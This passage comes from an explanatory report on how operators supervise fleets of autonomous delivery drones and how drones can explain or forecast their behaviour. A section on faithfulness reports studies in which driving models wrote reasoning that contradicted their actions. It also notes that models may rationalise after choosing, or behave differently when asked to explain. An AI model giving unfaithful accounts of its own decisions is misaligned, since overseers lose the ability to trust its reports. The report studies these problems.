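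The basic formula also assumes that the operator attends to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT):

Fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. If each drone waits 30 seconds on average, fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, falls from the original ten to seven. Adding the 15 seconds of reading lowers it to about 6.1.

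Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in 12 people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed their problem. Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's software. The drop was 36% even with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that adding advice to a busy screen can distract operators.

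Even with waiting time included, the formula describes an operator who is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time, which in the original example means more than seven drones. The formula also uses averages and treats the vehicles as identical and independent, but delivery drones share the same weather and swap jobs. If a sudden headwind makes all ten need a minute of attention at once, the last one waits nine minutes, though the average over the day may look fine.

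Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction time to rise with the size of the fleet, because the operator has more to remember. They also note that a designer can increase neglect time by slowing a robot down. A slower delivery drone, however, would make customers wait longer.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older models are too optimistic because neglect time mixes up what the robot can do with how people choose to spend their attention. Perkins measures the two separately, and across three experiments the new model predicted fan-out more accurately. The dissertation also covers group commands, such as telling every drone near a storm to hold. These let one person manage more machines but make it harder to observe and direct any one of them. The simple formula is still useful for comparing two message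 designs, but a company shouldn't use it to set a staffing ratio without testing how people perform as the fleet grows.

### Teammates or supervised tools

Some researchers think designers should drop the "team player" metaphor. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose argument the National Academies report sets out, doubts that designers can deliver a perfect teammate and fears that the word will mislead users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it plain that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, talk of teammates leads to designs that converse, imitate human social behaviour and leave responsibility unclear, while talk of tools leads to designs with predictable results and clear control. On Drone 7's screen, a teammate design might display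 "I thought I'd better take Package 2", while a tool design might display "Job changed to Package 2" with an undo button.

The National Academies committee replies that members of a team depend on one another to reach a common goal but needn't be equals. Soldiers, for example, have long worked with animals. The team metaphor lets designers draw on research into how members of good teams back each other up and adapt. The need for coordination also grows as machines become more capable. Johnson and Vera (2019) make a related case for "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategies a machine would need to work well in a team. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since the committee also holds that a human should be in charge.

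There is less evidence about human-AI teams than the popularity of the term implies. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers and found five main types of team, different enough that results from one may not apply to another. People managed others in 20 of the 54 studies, AI managed others in two, and AI advised in 32. The most common team was one person with one AI system, and no study combined several people with several AI systems. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) adds, from the same review, that nearly half of this literature concerns an assistant that acts only after the user has started the exchange, unlike Drone 7, which turns without being asked.

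Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes a position in between, proposing that people should at first treat opaque autonomous machines somewhat like working dogs, with the person as a handler who is clearly responsible for the outcome. Wood writes mainly about military systems. The comparison suits a drone operator who knows that Drone 7's gauge has misread twice this month, but it fits less well if the company gives each operator a different ten drones every morning.

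A delivery drone seems better described as a supervised tool than as a teammate, because it has no stake in the job and can't be held responsible for a failure. Designers can still use Klein and colleagues' list to test whether a drone is predictable and directable.

### From requirements to software

Engineers often build self-adapting systems around a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge). The operator has no part in this loop. For example, Drone 7 monitors its battery, finds the charge too low for the trip, plans a return and flies home. The knowledge it uses includes the map, the battery level at which it returns and the list of jobs.

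*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds the person to every phase of MAPE-K. In its design process, analysts question future users about eight factors, including observability, predictability, directability and common ground. During monitoring, the system also collects the operator's instructions, workload and response times. During analysis, it gives the operator live views, since a snapshot can be out of date within seconds, and ranks alerts so that essential ones always appear and others appear only if there is room. During planning, the operator can change the drone's plan, and the system can adjust its own messages, for example by sending fewer alerts when responses slow down. During execution, each side carries out its part, and the drone can ask for help when its confidence is low.

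The shared knowledge also records what the operator can usefully do at each moment, so that the screen can disable commands that no longer make sense. On Drone 7's screen, "continue to Package 1" would turn grey once the drone lacked the charge to get there. But if the charge reading were wrong, the screen could disable the command the operator needed.

When a person and an autonomous agent can both act, they may work against each other. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone flying near a river, where reflected sunlight disrupts its sensors and triggers an automatic landing. The operator orders it to climb, the automatic landing starts again, and the cycle repeats. They compare this with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software acting on a wrong reading pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Their simple remedy is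 to detect the cycle and suspend the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it. This would help if Drone 7 kept turning back because of a false low-battery reading, but if the battery really were low, it would disable the rule protecting the drone.

Airlines train two-pilot crews to work together using crew resource management, which offers another way to settle such conflicts. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) turned two rules from this training into software requirements for an automated copilot in an air taxi. The copilot must wait for an acknowledgement after telling the pilot something important, and the pilot has the final say.

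In one of their scenarios, tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable. The copilot notices that the satellite position differs from the readings of two other sensors, works out the correct position and warns the pilot, who can accept or reject the warning. One requirement is that the system must not change the sensor it is using if the pilot disagrees. The researchers proved mathematically that their model of the pilot and copilot meets this requirement, but the pilot could still be wrong about the sensor.

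The same pattern would suit a conflict between Drone 7's battery gauge and its flight time, with the operator making the final decision. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues assume that the pilot responds, and leave late or missing responses to future work. An operator with nine other drones to watch will sometimes miss a message, and Drone 7 can't hover indefinitely while it waits. In Cleland-Huang and colleagues' procedure for doubtful sightings, the drone waits for a set period and then takes back responsibility for the decision, and the system logs a "human failure to respond".

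### Responsibility without control

After an accident, that log entry could make the operator look negligent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an accident when that person had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

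An investigator can examine whether an operator had a real chance to intervene. The National Academies report cites five conditions for meaningful control from a NATO working group: freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Suppose an operator gets a message that Drone 7 has a failing motor and will come down in 15 seconds. The operator is busy with Drone 4 and takes all 15 seconds to notice and read the message, while Drone 7, at cruising speed, covers about 1,300 feet. The operator now understands the problem and has a "land now" button, but has no time left to use it.

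If the gauge wrongly shows a full battery, the operator has plenty of time to act but no reason to. Explanations can make the operator's position worse, because a record of clear messages makes the operator look well informed. A fair record would also show what else was on the screen, how long the operator had, which commands were available and whether the messages were true.

A company can settle part of the division of work between drones and operators before the first flight. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, recommend a written concept of operations that states who is responsible for what and when control passes between robot and person. For a delivery fleet, it could say that a drone with a failing motor chooses its own landing place, and that the operator is not responsible for a decision made with less than, say, 30 seconds' notice.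 The company would then be responsible for the fleet size, alarm settings and screen design.

Accountability can also help prevent repeat failures, as well as assign blame. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, describe a process in which one party gives an account of its conduct, another questions it, and a judgement follows, which may lead to compensation, a sanction or a change that prevents a repeat. They ask what software agents would need to take part. Drone 7 could report its gauge reading and the rule it applied. If the reading proved false, punishing the drone would achieve nothing, but the company could replace the gauge and add a check to the rest of the fleet.

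## Methods for explaining what a drone is doing now

To tell the operator why Drone 7 turned, its software has to find the reason in its records and put it into a sentence within seconds. How well it can do this depends on how the drone makes decisions. Some drones follow written plans, while others compare scores for possible routes. A drone may also use a neural network trained by trial and error, which contains no rules a person could read.

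### How a BDI agent chooses

A BDI agent is comparatively easy to explain because its program already contains things that work as reasons. Its designers write a library of plans. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* formally models each plan as a triggering event, a condition the agent must believe is true, and a list of steps. A new order might trigger a delivery plan. The plan's condition might be that the package is waiting and the battery can cover the trip, and its steps would be to fly to the shop, collect the package and deliver it.

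On each pass through its loop, the agent updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, finds the plans that the latest events trigger, and checks their conditions against its beliefs. It then commits to a plan, which becomes its intention, and carries out the next step. The agent can have conflicting desires but not conflicting intentions. Mualla and colleagues point out that the agent's information counts as belief, not knowledge, because it may be wrong or out of date.

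Software could print the whole record, but most of it would be irrelevant to the turn. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* reports a study in which 33 people read about surprising actions by a kitchen robot and rated six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the action scored about 1.5, and those that gave only the overall goal scored about 1.6. A long list of current beliefs scored 3.9, and a short statement of the conditions that decided the action scored 4.4. These ratings suggest that the software should look for the few beliefs that decided the action, although the explanations people like to read may differ from those that help them supervise.

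### Comparing old and new plans

Mualla and colleagues designed the Human-Agent Explainability Architecture (HAExA) for package delivery. Each drone writes messages about its own behaviour, and a program called the assistant agent edits them before the operator sees them.

To decide whether it needs to write a message, the drone compares its current beliefs (B) with its previous ones (B_old), and its current intentions (I) with its previous ones (I_old):

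ΔB = (B \ B_old) ∪ (B_old \ B)

ΔI = (I \ I_old) ∪ (I_old \ I)

B \ B_old contains the new beliefs, B_old \ B contains the dropped ones, and the symbol ∪ combines the two lists. The software removes redundant entries and counts the rest. It writes a message if the number of changed beliefs, |ΔB|, or the number of changed intentions, |ΔI|, exceeds its own threshold.

Suppose both thresholds are 1, and Drone 7 is halfway to Package 1 when it learns that Drone 3 has delivered it.

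| | Before | After | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Package 1 is waiting. Package 2 is waiting. The battery is sufficient. | Drone 3 has delivered Package 1. Package 2 is waiting. The battery is sufficient. | "Package 1 is waiting" has gone. "Drone 3 has delivered Package 1" is new. Total: 2 |
| Intentions | Deliver Package 1. | Deliver Package 2. | "Deliver Package 1" has gone. "Deliver Package 2" is new. Total: 2 |

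Both totals exceed 1, so the drone writes a message. HAExA treats the situation as abnormal because a large change in beliefs has led to a large change in intentions, so the message is a contrastive explanation. It combines the new action from the drone's current plan, the abandoned action from its old plan, and the condition that separates them, as in "Drone 7 is going to Package 2 instead of Package 1 because Drone 3 has delivered Package 1." HAExA can leave out "instead of Package 1" when the operator is likely to infer it. In a normal situation, the drone would write a routine explanation, which gives the current step and sometimes its reason, such as "Drone 7 is going to the charging station because its battery is low."

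The result depends on how the designers write the beliefs. If the software treats the two changed entries as one change in the status of Package 1, the total is 1, which no longer exceeds the threshold. Counting also gives every belief the same weight. "Motor 3 is failing" and a new wind reading each add one to the total, and a minute of gusty wind could change five beliefs that the operator does not need to hear about. A change of intention is a better signal, because every job swap produces one.

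A belief that changed just before the turn may not have caused it. If the wind picks up in the same second that Drone 3 delivers Package 1, both changes appear in ΔB. To choose which one to put after "because", the software has to check which belief is used in the condition of the old or new plan.

### Editing messages from ten drones

The assistant agent receives messages from all ten drones, so it can correct a message based on only one drone's information. Suppose Drone 7 has a record that its job changed but not of the reason, and reports only "going to Package 2". The assistant has Drone 3's delivery report and can add the contrast with the earlier job and the reason for the change. It also checks for conflicts, such as two drones reporting that they have the same package, and removes details the operator doesn't need. When many drones are flying, it can merge their messages, so that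 three reports of a headwind become "Drones 2, 7 and 9 are returning because of a headwind."

All this assumes a reliable network, as Mualla and colleagues acknowledge. If Drone 3's report arrives late, the assistant can't use it to correct Drone 7. The assistant also wouldn't notice a faulty battery gauge by comparing drones, because no other drone measures Drone 7's battery.

The assistant then filters the messages. With only a few drones, it may show everything. A static filter drops every message below a fixed priority, which the drones assign when they write the messages. An adaptive filter, which Mualla and colleagues compared with the static one in a study of 90 people, responds to the number of messages. It has three thresholds, which designers have to set by experiment. With thresholds of 4, 8 and 12, it would work like this:

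| Number of messages | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Shows every message in full |
| 5 to 8 | Shortens contrastive explanations to routine ones |
| 9 to 12 | Shows fewer messages, but keeps the contrasts |
| 13 or more | Shows fewer messages and shortens them |

This table assumes that the assistant applies only the highest threshold that the number of messages exceeds. The published formulas don't specify this. Nine is above both 4 and 8, so if the assistant applied both rules, it would shorten the messages and reduce their number, and the top threshold would have no effect.

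The formulas also don't determine which messages to drop. If a storm makes eight drones turn back while Drone 7 reports a failing motor, a filter that keeps the most common message would hide the most urgent one. A delivery company would need to exempt safety warnings from the filter. Shortening messages also has a drawback, because the assistant removes the "instead of" wording when several drones are changing their plans, which is when the operator is most likely to be surprised.

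### Leaving out what both choices share

HAExA uses the old plan as its contrast, but the operator may have a different alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm that can answer "why did you do X instead of F?" for any F the agent could have chosen.

The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree, a diagram with an overall goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the ends of the branches. For some goals, the agent must complete every branch below them, and for others it must choose one. To explain an action fully, the algorithm collects the goals above it, the beliefs that made it possible, the beliefs that ruled out other options, and any preference for the chosen option over the other available options.

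For a contrastive explanation, the algorithm then removes the goals above both the action and the alternative, along with the conditions for those goals. It also removes the conditions for earlier steps, assuming that someone who asks about this action found the earlier ones unsurprising.

Suppose Drone 7's tree has the overall goal "serve orders", which requires the drone to take off and then choose a package. The operator asks why it flew to Package 2's shop instead of Package 1's.

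| Reason | In the full explanation | In the contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal is to serve orders | Yes | No, because either package would serve this goal |
| The launch pad was clear | Yes | No, because this concerns an earlier step |
| Its goal is to deliver Package 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Package 2 is waiting | Yes | Yes |
| It has enough charge to reach that shop | Yes | Yes |
| Package 1 is no longer waiting | Yes | Yes |

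In Winikoff's main example, an agent fetches coffee from a staff kitchen using its own access card. The full explanation of why it used that card contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Comparing the agent's choice with an alternative can cut the explanation to four reasons, or fewer when the two options differ only in a detail. If someone asks why the agent used its own card instead of borrowing one, only two reasons remain, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own.

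Winikoff also generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 goals and actions. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length no matter how long the full one became. This is encouraging for complicated drones, although random trees may not resemble a real delivery program. Explanations could still get long in a busy fleet, because the algorithm may include a reason about every other option at the point where the two being compared separate. With five packages to choose from, an answer about Packages 1 and 2 could mention the other three.

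A contrastive explanation that guesses the wrong alternative can leave out the most important reason. In one of Winikoff's examples, a search-and-rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The full explanation mentions the low battery. The contrastive explanation assumes the alternative was charging, and gives as its reason that the drone was not yet at the station. This is true but useless to an operator who expected the drone to go to the responder, and participants in Winikoff's user study preferred the full explanation in this case. Winikoff recommends letting people state the alternative. If they ask only "why?", the algorithm keeps every reason relevant to at least one possible alternative, so the answer is longer but less likely to omit the reason they need.

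### What another route would have cost

Winikoff's algorithm can report that Drone 7 preferred one option, but the operator may want to know by how much. A planner that calculates costs can provide this. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, start with a planner that adds up several costs, each multiplied by a weight that represents its importance:

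Total cost = (weight 1 × cost 1) + (weight 2 × cost 2) + …

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which each action has possible results with known probabilities. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest expected total. For Drone 7, this total might be a weighted sum of flight time, battery use and the risk of an emergency landing. Suppose the weights are 1 for each minute, 0.5 for each percentage point of battery, and 2 for each emergency landing expected in 10,000 flights.

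| Route | Time | Battery used | Emergency landings per 10,000 flights | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the building site | 6 minutes | 12% | 1 | 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 |
| Direct | 5 minutes | 10% | 3 | 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 |

Drone 7 flies around the site instead of taking the direct route. Sukkerd and colleagues use a sentence template that gives the alternative's benefits, then its drawbacks, then the judgement. For Drone 7, the template would produce: "I could save 1 minute and 2% of the battery by flying direct. However, this would raise the expected number of emergency landings from 1 to 3 per 10,000 flights. I decided not to do that because the savings are not worth the extra risk."

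To find a useful alternative, the software takes each cost in turn and searches for the best plan that reduces it by at least a minimum amount. Designers set this minimum because an operator would learn nothing from a route that is only two seconds faster. The alternative must also be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. If no plan could reduce the flight time, the software reports that the time is already as short as possible.

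An operator can also suggest an alternative. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes methods that turn the suggestion into a rule, make a new plan that obeys it, and compare it with the original. If the operator asks "why not fly along the river?", the planner calculates a river route and reports the extra minutes or risk. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) proposes letting people refine such questions over several rounds. This avoids guessing what the operator has in mind, but each new plan takes time to calculate and read.

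Route planners for delivery drones already make such trade-offs. The planner in *Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments* (2026) accounts for wind and limited battery, and penalises uncertainty. In the paper's tests, a simpler method that minimised energy use at each step without planning ahead failed on more than 67% of missions. A detour that looks wasteful on the operator's map may therefore be needed to get the drone home, and comparing it with the more direct route would show why.

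Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 people who judged routes for a robot delivering packages inside a building. Each person received a list of priorities, such as a dollar cost for each second of travel, and decided whether the robot's route was the best available under those priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half also saw explanations of the alternatives. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. Under the study's statistical model, when the robot's priorities differed from the person's, a typical participant would be right about 44% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one.

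Those results matter for supervision because, as Garlan reports, people without explanations tended to agree with the robot even when its priorities were wrong. However, participants could use a calculator and had no other robots to watch. The company must also consider whether the weights behind "not worth the extra risk" are right, since someone chose them. In the Drone 7 example, the weight on emergency landings is 2, and the drone would take the direct route if it were less than 1.

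### When the drone has learned its behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding it for good results over many trials. The resulting controller may have no readable plan or list of beliefs. It takes in numbers such as position and signal strength, and a neural network scores each possible action. An explanation has to begin with how each input affects those scores.

Meer, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management*, do this for a drone that chooses which mobile phone mast to connect to. They use Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the inputs that produced it. For input i, the value is:

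ψᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, and v is the score the network gives using only the inputs in brackets. The formula finds how much adding i to each possible group changes the score, then takes a weighted average of those changes.

Suppose the score for switching masts is 0.2 with no information, 0.6 with signal strength alone, 0.4 with the amount of unsent data alone, and 0.9 with both. Adding signal strength raises the score by 0.4 when it comes first and by 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The value for unsent data is the average of 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

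With many inputs there are too many groups to check, so Meer and colleagues use a faster approximation. They found that the amount of unsent data had the most influence, both in simulation and in measurements from about 90 real flights. Their controller also switched masts less often than a conventional system, with a median of 12 switches compared with 75. A company would therefore have a reason to use the controller, which makes it worth explaining.

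A Shapley value shows which inputs mattered but not what the drone was trying to achieve. If "position" had the highest value when Drone 7 turned, the operator still wouldn't know whether the drone was saving energy or had changed jobs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) uses a saliency map, a picture that marks the most influential inputs, and the map has the same limitation.

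*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) comes closer to a planner's explanation. It compares the average reward for the action the controller chose with the rewards for other actions, over 1,000 simulated runs. The comparison shows what the controller generally gains from turning, but the average may do little to explain a particular turn in windy conditions.

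### Putting reasons into words

Meer and colleagues give the Shapley values, the inputs and the network's scores to a language model, which writes a sentence for the operator. In their example, the drone switched masts because the new signal was 40% stronger, and having no unsent data reduced the disruption. They warn that a language model can invent details, so they restrict it to prepared templates, attach a confidence score and have people check the results.

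The quality of the explanation depends on the language model's input. *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025) proposes giving the language model the path a learned controller chose, so that it can write that a drone moved east to save energy and meet a deadline. But the drone could have taken the same path to avoid a crane. Without a record of how the controller scored its options, any purpose the language model gives is a guess.

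*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) presents a system that uses camera images and a robot's predicted path to explain the robot's movements in real time. The experiments in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) produced accurate explanations of unexpected behaviour, provided that the robot's own models contained terms that made sense in English. The named beliefs of a BDI drone, such as "Package 1 delivered", meet that condition, but the numbers inside a neural network don't.

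An expert can supply the reasons for a vehicle's behaviour. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, asked an expert to talk through videos of underwater vehicles and turned the commentary into a tree of possible reasons. When an operator asked why a vehicle was spiralling upwards, the system might offer two reasons with medium confidence: it was getting a satellite position fix, or it was moving to a safe depth. Once more data arrived, the system could confirm one with high confidence. This method works with any kind of controller, even a neural network, and the operator can see from the confidence levels that the system is inferring the reason. But the reasons come from what the expert knows about such vehicles, not from the program that made the decision.

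*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) first turns the record of an agent's actions into a structured report, then has a language model write an account from it. Either step can introduce errors, so the study checks the account against both the report and the original record. If the report left out Drone 3's delivery, an account of Drone 7's turn could match the report and still omit the reason for the turn.

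### Does the stated reason match the cause?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system made its decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) contrasts this with a plausible explanation, which only has to sound reasonable to people.

Engineers can test whether an explanation gives the drone's actual reason by changing that reason and repeating the decision. Suppose Drone 7 turned "because Drone 3 has delivered Package 1". Engineers load the same moment into a simulator, change Drone 7's belief to "Package 1 is still waiting", and leave everything else the same. If the simulated drone still turns, something else was enough to make it turn. This doesn't always prove that the explanation was false. If Drone 3 had delivered Package 1 and Drone 7's battery was also low, either reason would have been enough on its own, so engineers also have to test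 changing both together.

A BDI agent should usually pass, because the same beliefs and plan conditions produce both its action and its explanation. It can still fail if the software explains the action with a belief that merely changed at the same time. A planner should pass if it explains a route with the costs it used to choose that route. A system is much less certain to pass when a separate language model writes the explanation.

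Some robots use one model to produce both written reasoning and movements, but the reasoning may not match the movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined such models for driving. When they added a cyclist to a road scene, one model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Another wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. On 200 driving scenes, they also found that training could improve a model's driving even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

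Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to keep its description of the scene, its justification and its action consistent. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61% of its responses passed every consistency check, compared with 43% for a model trained only to follow expert drivers' paths. They also added hazards such as fires and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded for the right reason in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for an existing driving model, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, which may have lowered all the scores. Consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since a model could choose its action first and then write reasoning to match.

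*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests this more directly by making a robot act after only part of its reasoning and measuring how much the action changes. If the action stays the same, the missing reasoning probably had little effect. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) found that training a robot to imitate written reasoning was not enough to connect the reasoning to the task. When conditions changed, the robot's performance fell by 32.0 percentage points, almost the same as the 31.6-point fall for a model without reasoning. The robot also needed further training that rewarded successful actions.

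However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that studies of the internal workings of sufficiently large models show that written reasoning can help cause their answers. A company therefore can't assume that a drone's written reasons are faithful or unfaithful, and has to test the system it uses. The test needs care, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a language model for an explanation can make it perform worse. The model may therefore behave differently when it explains its decisions than when it doesn't.

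### A faithful report of a false belief

An explanation can be faithful to a drone's decision and still mislead the operator. Suppose Drone 7's gauge reads 24% when its battery is nearly full, and the drone sends the message "returning to base, battery low." The message passes the test of faithfulness because the low reading did cause the turn. When engineers change the reading to 90% in simulation, the drone continues to Package 1. But an operator who believes the message will cancel a delivery unnecessarily.

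*Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposes separately checking whether each reasoning step is supported by what the system perceived. This would catch a language model mentioning a headwind that the drone's sensors didn't record, but it would miss the broken gauge's error because the drone did receive a reading of "24%".

| What happened | Did the stated reason cause the turn? | Does it match the drone's data? | Is it true? |
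|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 7 reports that Drone 3 has delivered Package 1, which it has | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone 7 reports a low battery because of a faulty gauge | Yes | Yes | No |
| A language model blames a real headwind, but a job swap caused the turn | No | Yes | Yes |
| A language model invents a headwind | No | No | No |

Beliefs can also be false because they are out of date. In the 2019 design by Mualla and colleagues, a competitor's drone may collect a package without the customer telling anyone. Drone 7 would keep flying to the shop and reporting "going to Package 1". Its beliefs and intentions would not have changed, so HAExA's comparison would find nothing to explain until the drone arrived and detected that the package was gone.

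An explanation can name the sensor reading that the drone acted on. If engineers change the simulated battery's real charge but leave the gauge at 24%, Drone 7 still turns for home, which shows that it is responding to the reading rather than the charge. "Returning to base because the gauge reads 24%" is therefore more accurate than "returning to base because the battery is low", and the operator also learns which instrument could be wrong.

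## Methods for warning that a drone will depart from its normal behaviour

If the operator doesn't learn why Drone 7 is turning until it turns, they have little time to reassign its package or clear a landing pad. An earlier warning would help more, but the software then has to explain something that may never happen. Planned contingencies are the easiest departures to predict, because designers have written down the conditions that cause them. Malfunctions are harder to predict, because no rule in the drone's program describes them.

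### Stating the conditions in advance

The simplest warning is a rule with its exception, such as "Drone 7 flies direct unless the headwind exceeds 30 mph." An operator who knows this rule and sees the headwind reach 28 mph can expect a change without another message. If a drone follows written plans, software can copy such rules from the plans' conditions. If a neural network controls the drone, the software has to infer the rules from the network's behaviour, because the network has no written conditions.

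*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes an early method that works with both hand-written and learned controllers, including neural networks. Programmers first supply a list of yes-or-no conditions that people understand, such as "battery below 25%". The software records which conditions hold each time the controller takes a particular action, then searches for a short description that covers those cases and no others.

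Suppose an operator asks when Drone 7 returns to base early, and the vocabulary contains three conditions: low battery, strong headwind and a package on board. These make eight combinations, and in simulation the drone returns early in five of them.

| | Empty | Carrying a package |
|---|---|---|
| Battery 25% or more, headwind up to 30 mph | Continues | Continues |
| Battery 25% or more, headwind above 30 mph | Continues | Returns |
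| Battery below 25%, headwind up to 30 mph | Returns | Returns |
| Battery below 25%, headwind above 30 mph | Returns | Returns |

The software can reduce the five cases to one sentence: "Drone 7 returns if its battery is below 25%, or if it is carrying a package in a headwind above 30 mph." It can use only the conditions in its vocabulary. If ice on the propellers also makes the drone turn back, but the programmers supplied no condition for ice, the software will leave ice out of the summary or attribute those turns to something else.

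*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends such questions to teams of robots. Its algorithm answers "what do the robots do when these conditions hold?" by finding each robot's most frequent action and putting it into a sentence template. This describes normal behaviour well but is poor at warning of departures from it. If Drone 7 flies on through 95 of 100 strong headwinds and turns back in the other five, the answer will be that it flies on. To learn about the exceptions, an operator has to ask when the drone turns back.

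Later work covers longer plans. In the user study in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), participants answered an average of 3.1 of 4 questions correctly when they received explanations of every failure in a proposed sequence of tasks. They averaged 0.6 with an older method that explained only the first failure and sometimes missed that robots had to cooperate. Similarly, a delivery operator who hears only that the shop's pickup stand is occupied may send Drone 7 again once the stand is free, without learning that the battery wouldn't last the trip.

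*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers robots that have no central controller. Its explanations include how one robot's task depends on another's, and participants rated them higher than baseline explanations that described each robot separately.

Operators could also learn a drone's rules before their shift. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes showing people a robot's mistakes along with its good behaviour and asking them to reflect on what they believe its rules are. But even operators who know the rules well would have to watch the wind and battery of ten drones to see when an exception was about to apply.

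### Monitoring what the plan relies on

Software that has a list of what each plan relies on can monitor a drone for signs that it will depart from its normal behaviour. Drone 7's flight to a shop, for example, relies on an accurate battery gauge, working motors, a clear pickup stand and wind close to the forecast.

Some assumptions are implicit in an instruction. For example, "Leave it on the garden table" assumes that there is a table and that nobody is eating at it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) treats such assumptions as conditions that a robot should check against its current picture of the world before acting.

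Other checks can take place before each flight. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates whether a system meets a requirement, given a model that includes the probability of each event. In an example from Garlan, the requirement is a probability of success above 0.8. Before each run, the 2026 paper's system builds a model from current conditions and calculates upper and lower bounds on how badly its rules could perform. It keeps the rules only if the less favourable bound meets every requirement. Otherwise, it tries other sets of rules from its library. In a delivery fleet, such a switch would be worth announcing with a message such as "Drone 7 is using its high-wind rules today and may turn back earlier than usual."

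Conditions can also change after takeoff. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes software that translates a robot's written specification into a monitor. The monitor compares the situation before and after an action and checks whether the change broke any assumption, such as when an obstacle moves from a walkway into an aisle.

In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), programs that play video games declare the assumptions behind each rule and check them at every step. When an assumption fails, the program skips the rules that rely on it and uses lower-priority ones. Under the instructions for writing these programs, an assumption that nothing ever contradicts is uninformative, and a check should return no answer when in doubt rather than always pass. The same concern applies to Drone 7's battery gauge, because a check that the gauge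 is sending a number will pass even when the number is wrong. Checking whether the charge is falling at about the expected rate could expose a fault.

### Drone 7 in a rising headwind

A yes-or-no check detects a broken assumption only after it has broken. To warn earlier, the software has to track the margin, which is how far a condition is from the point at which the drone would change its behaviour.

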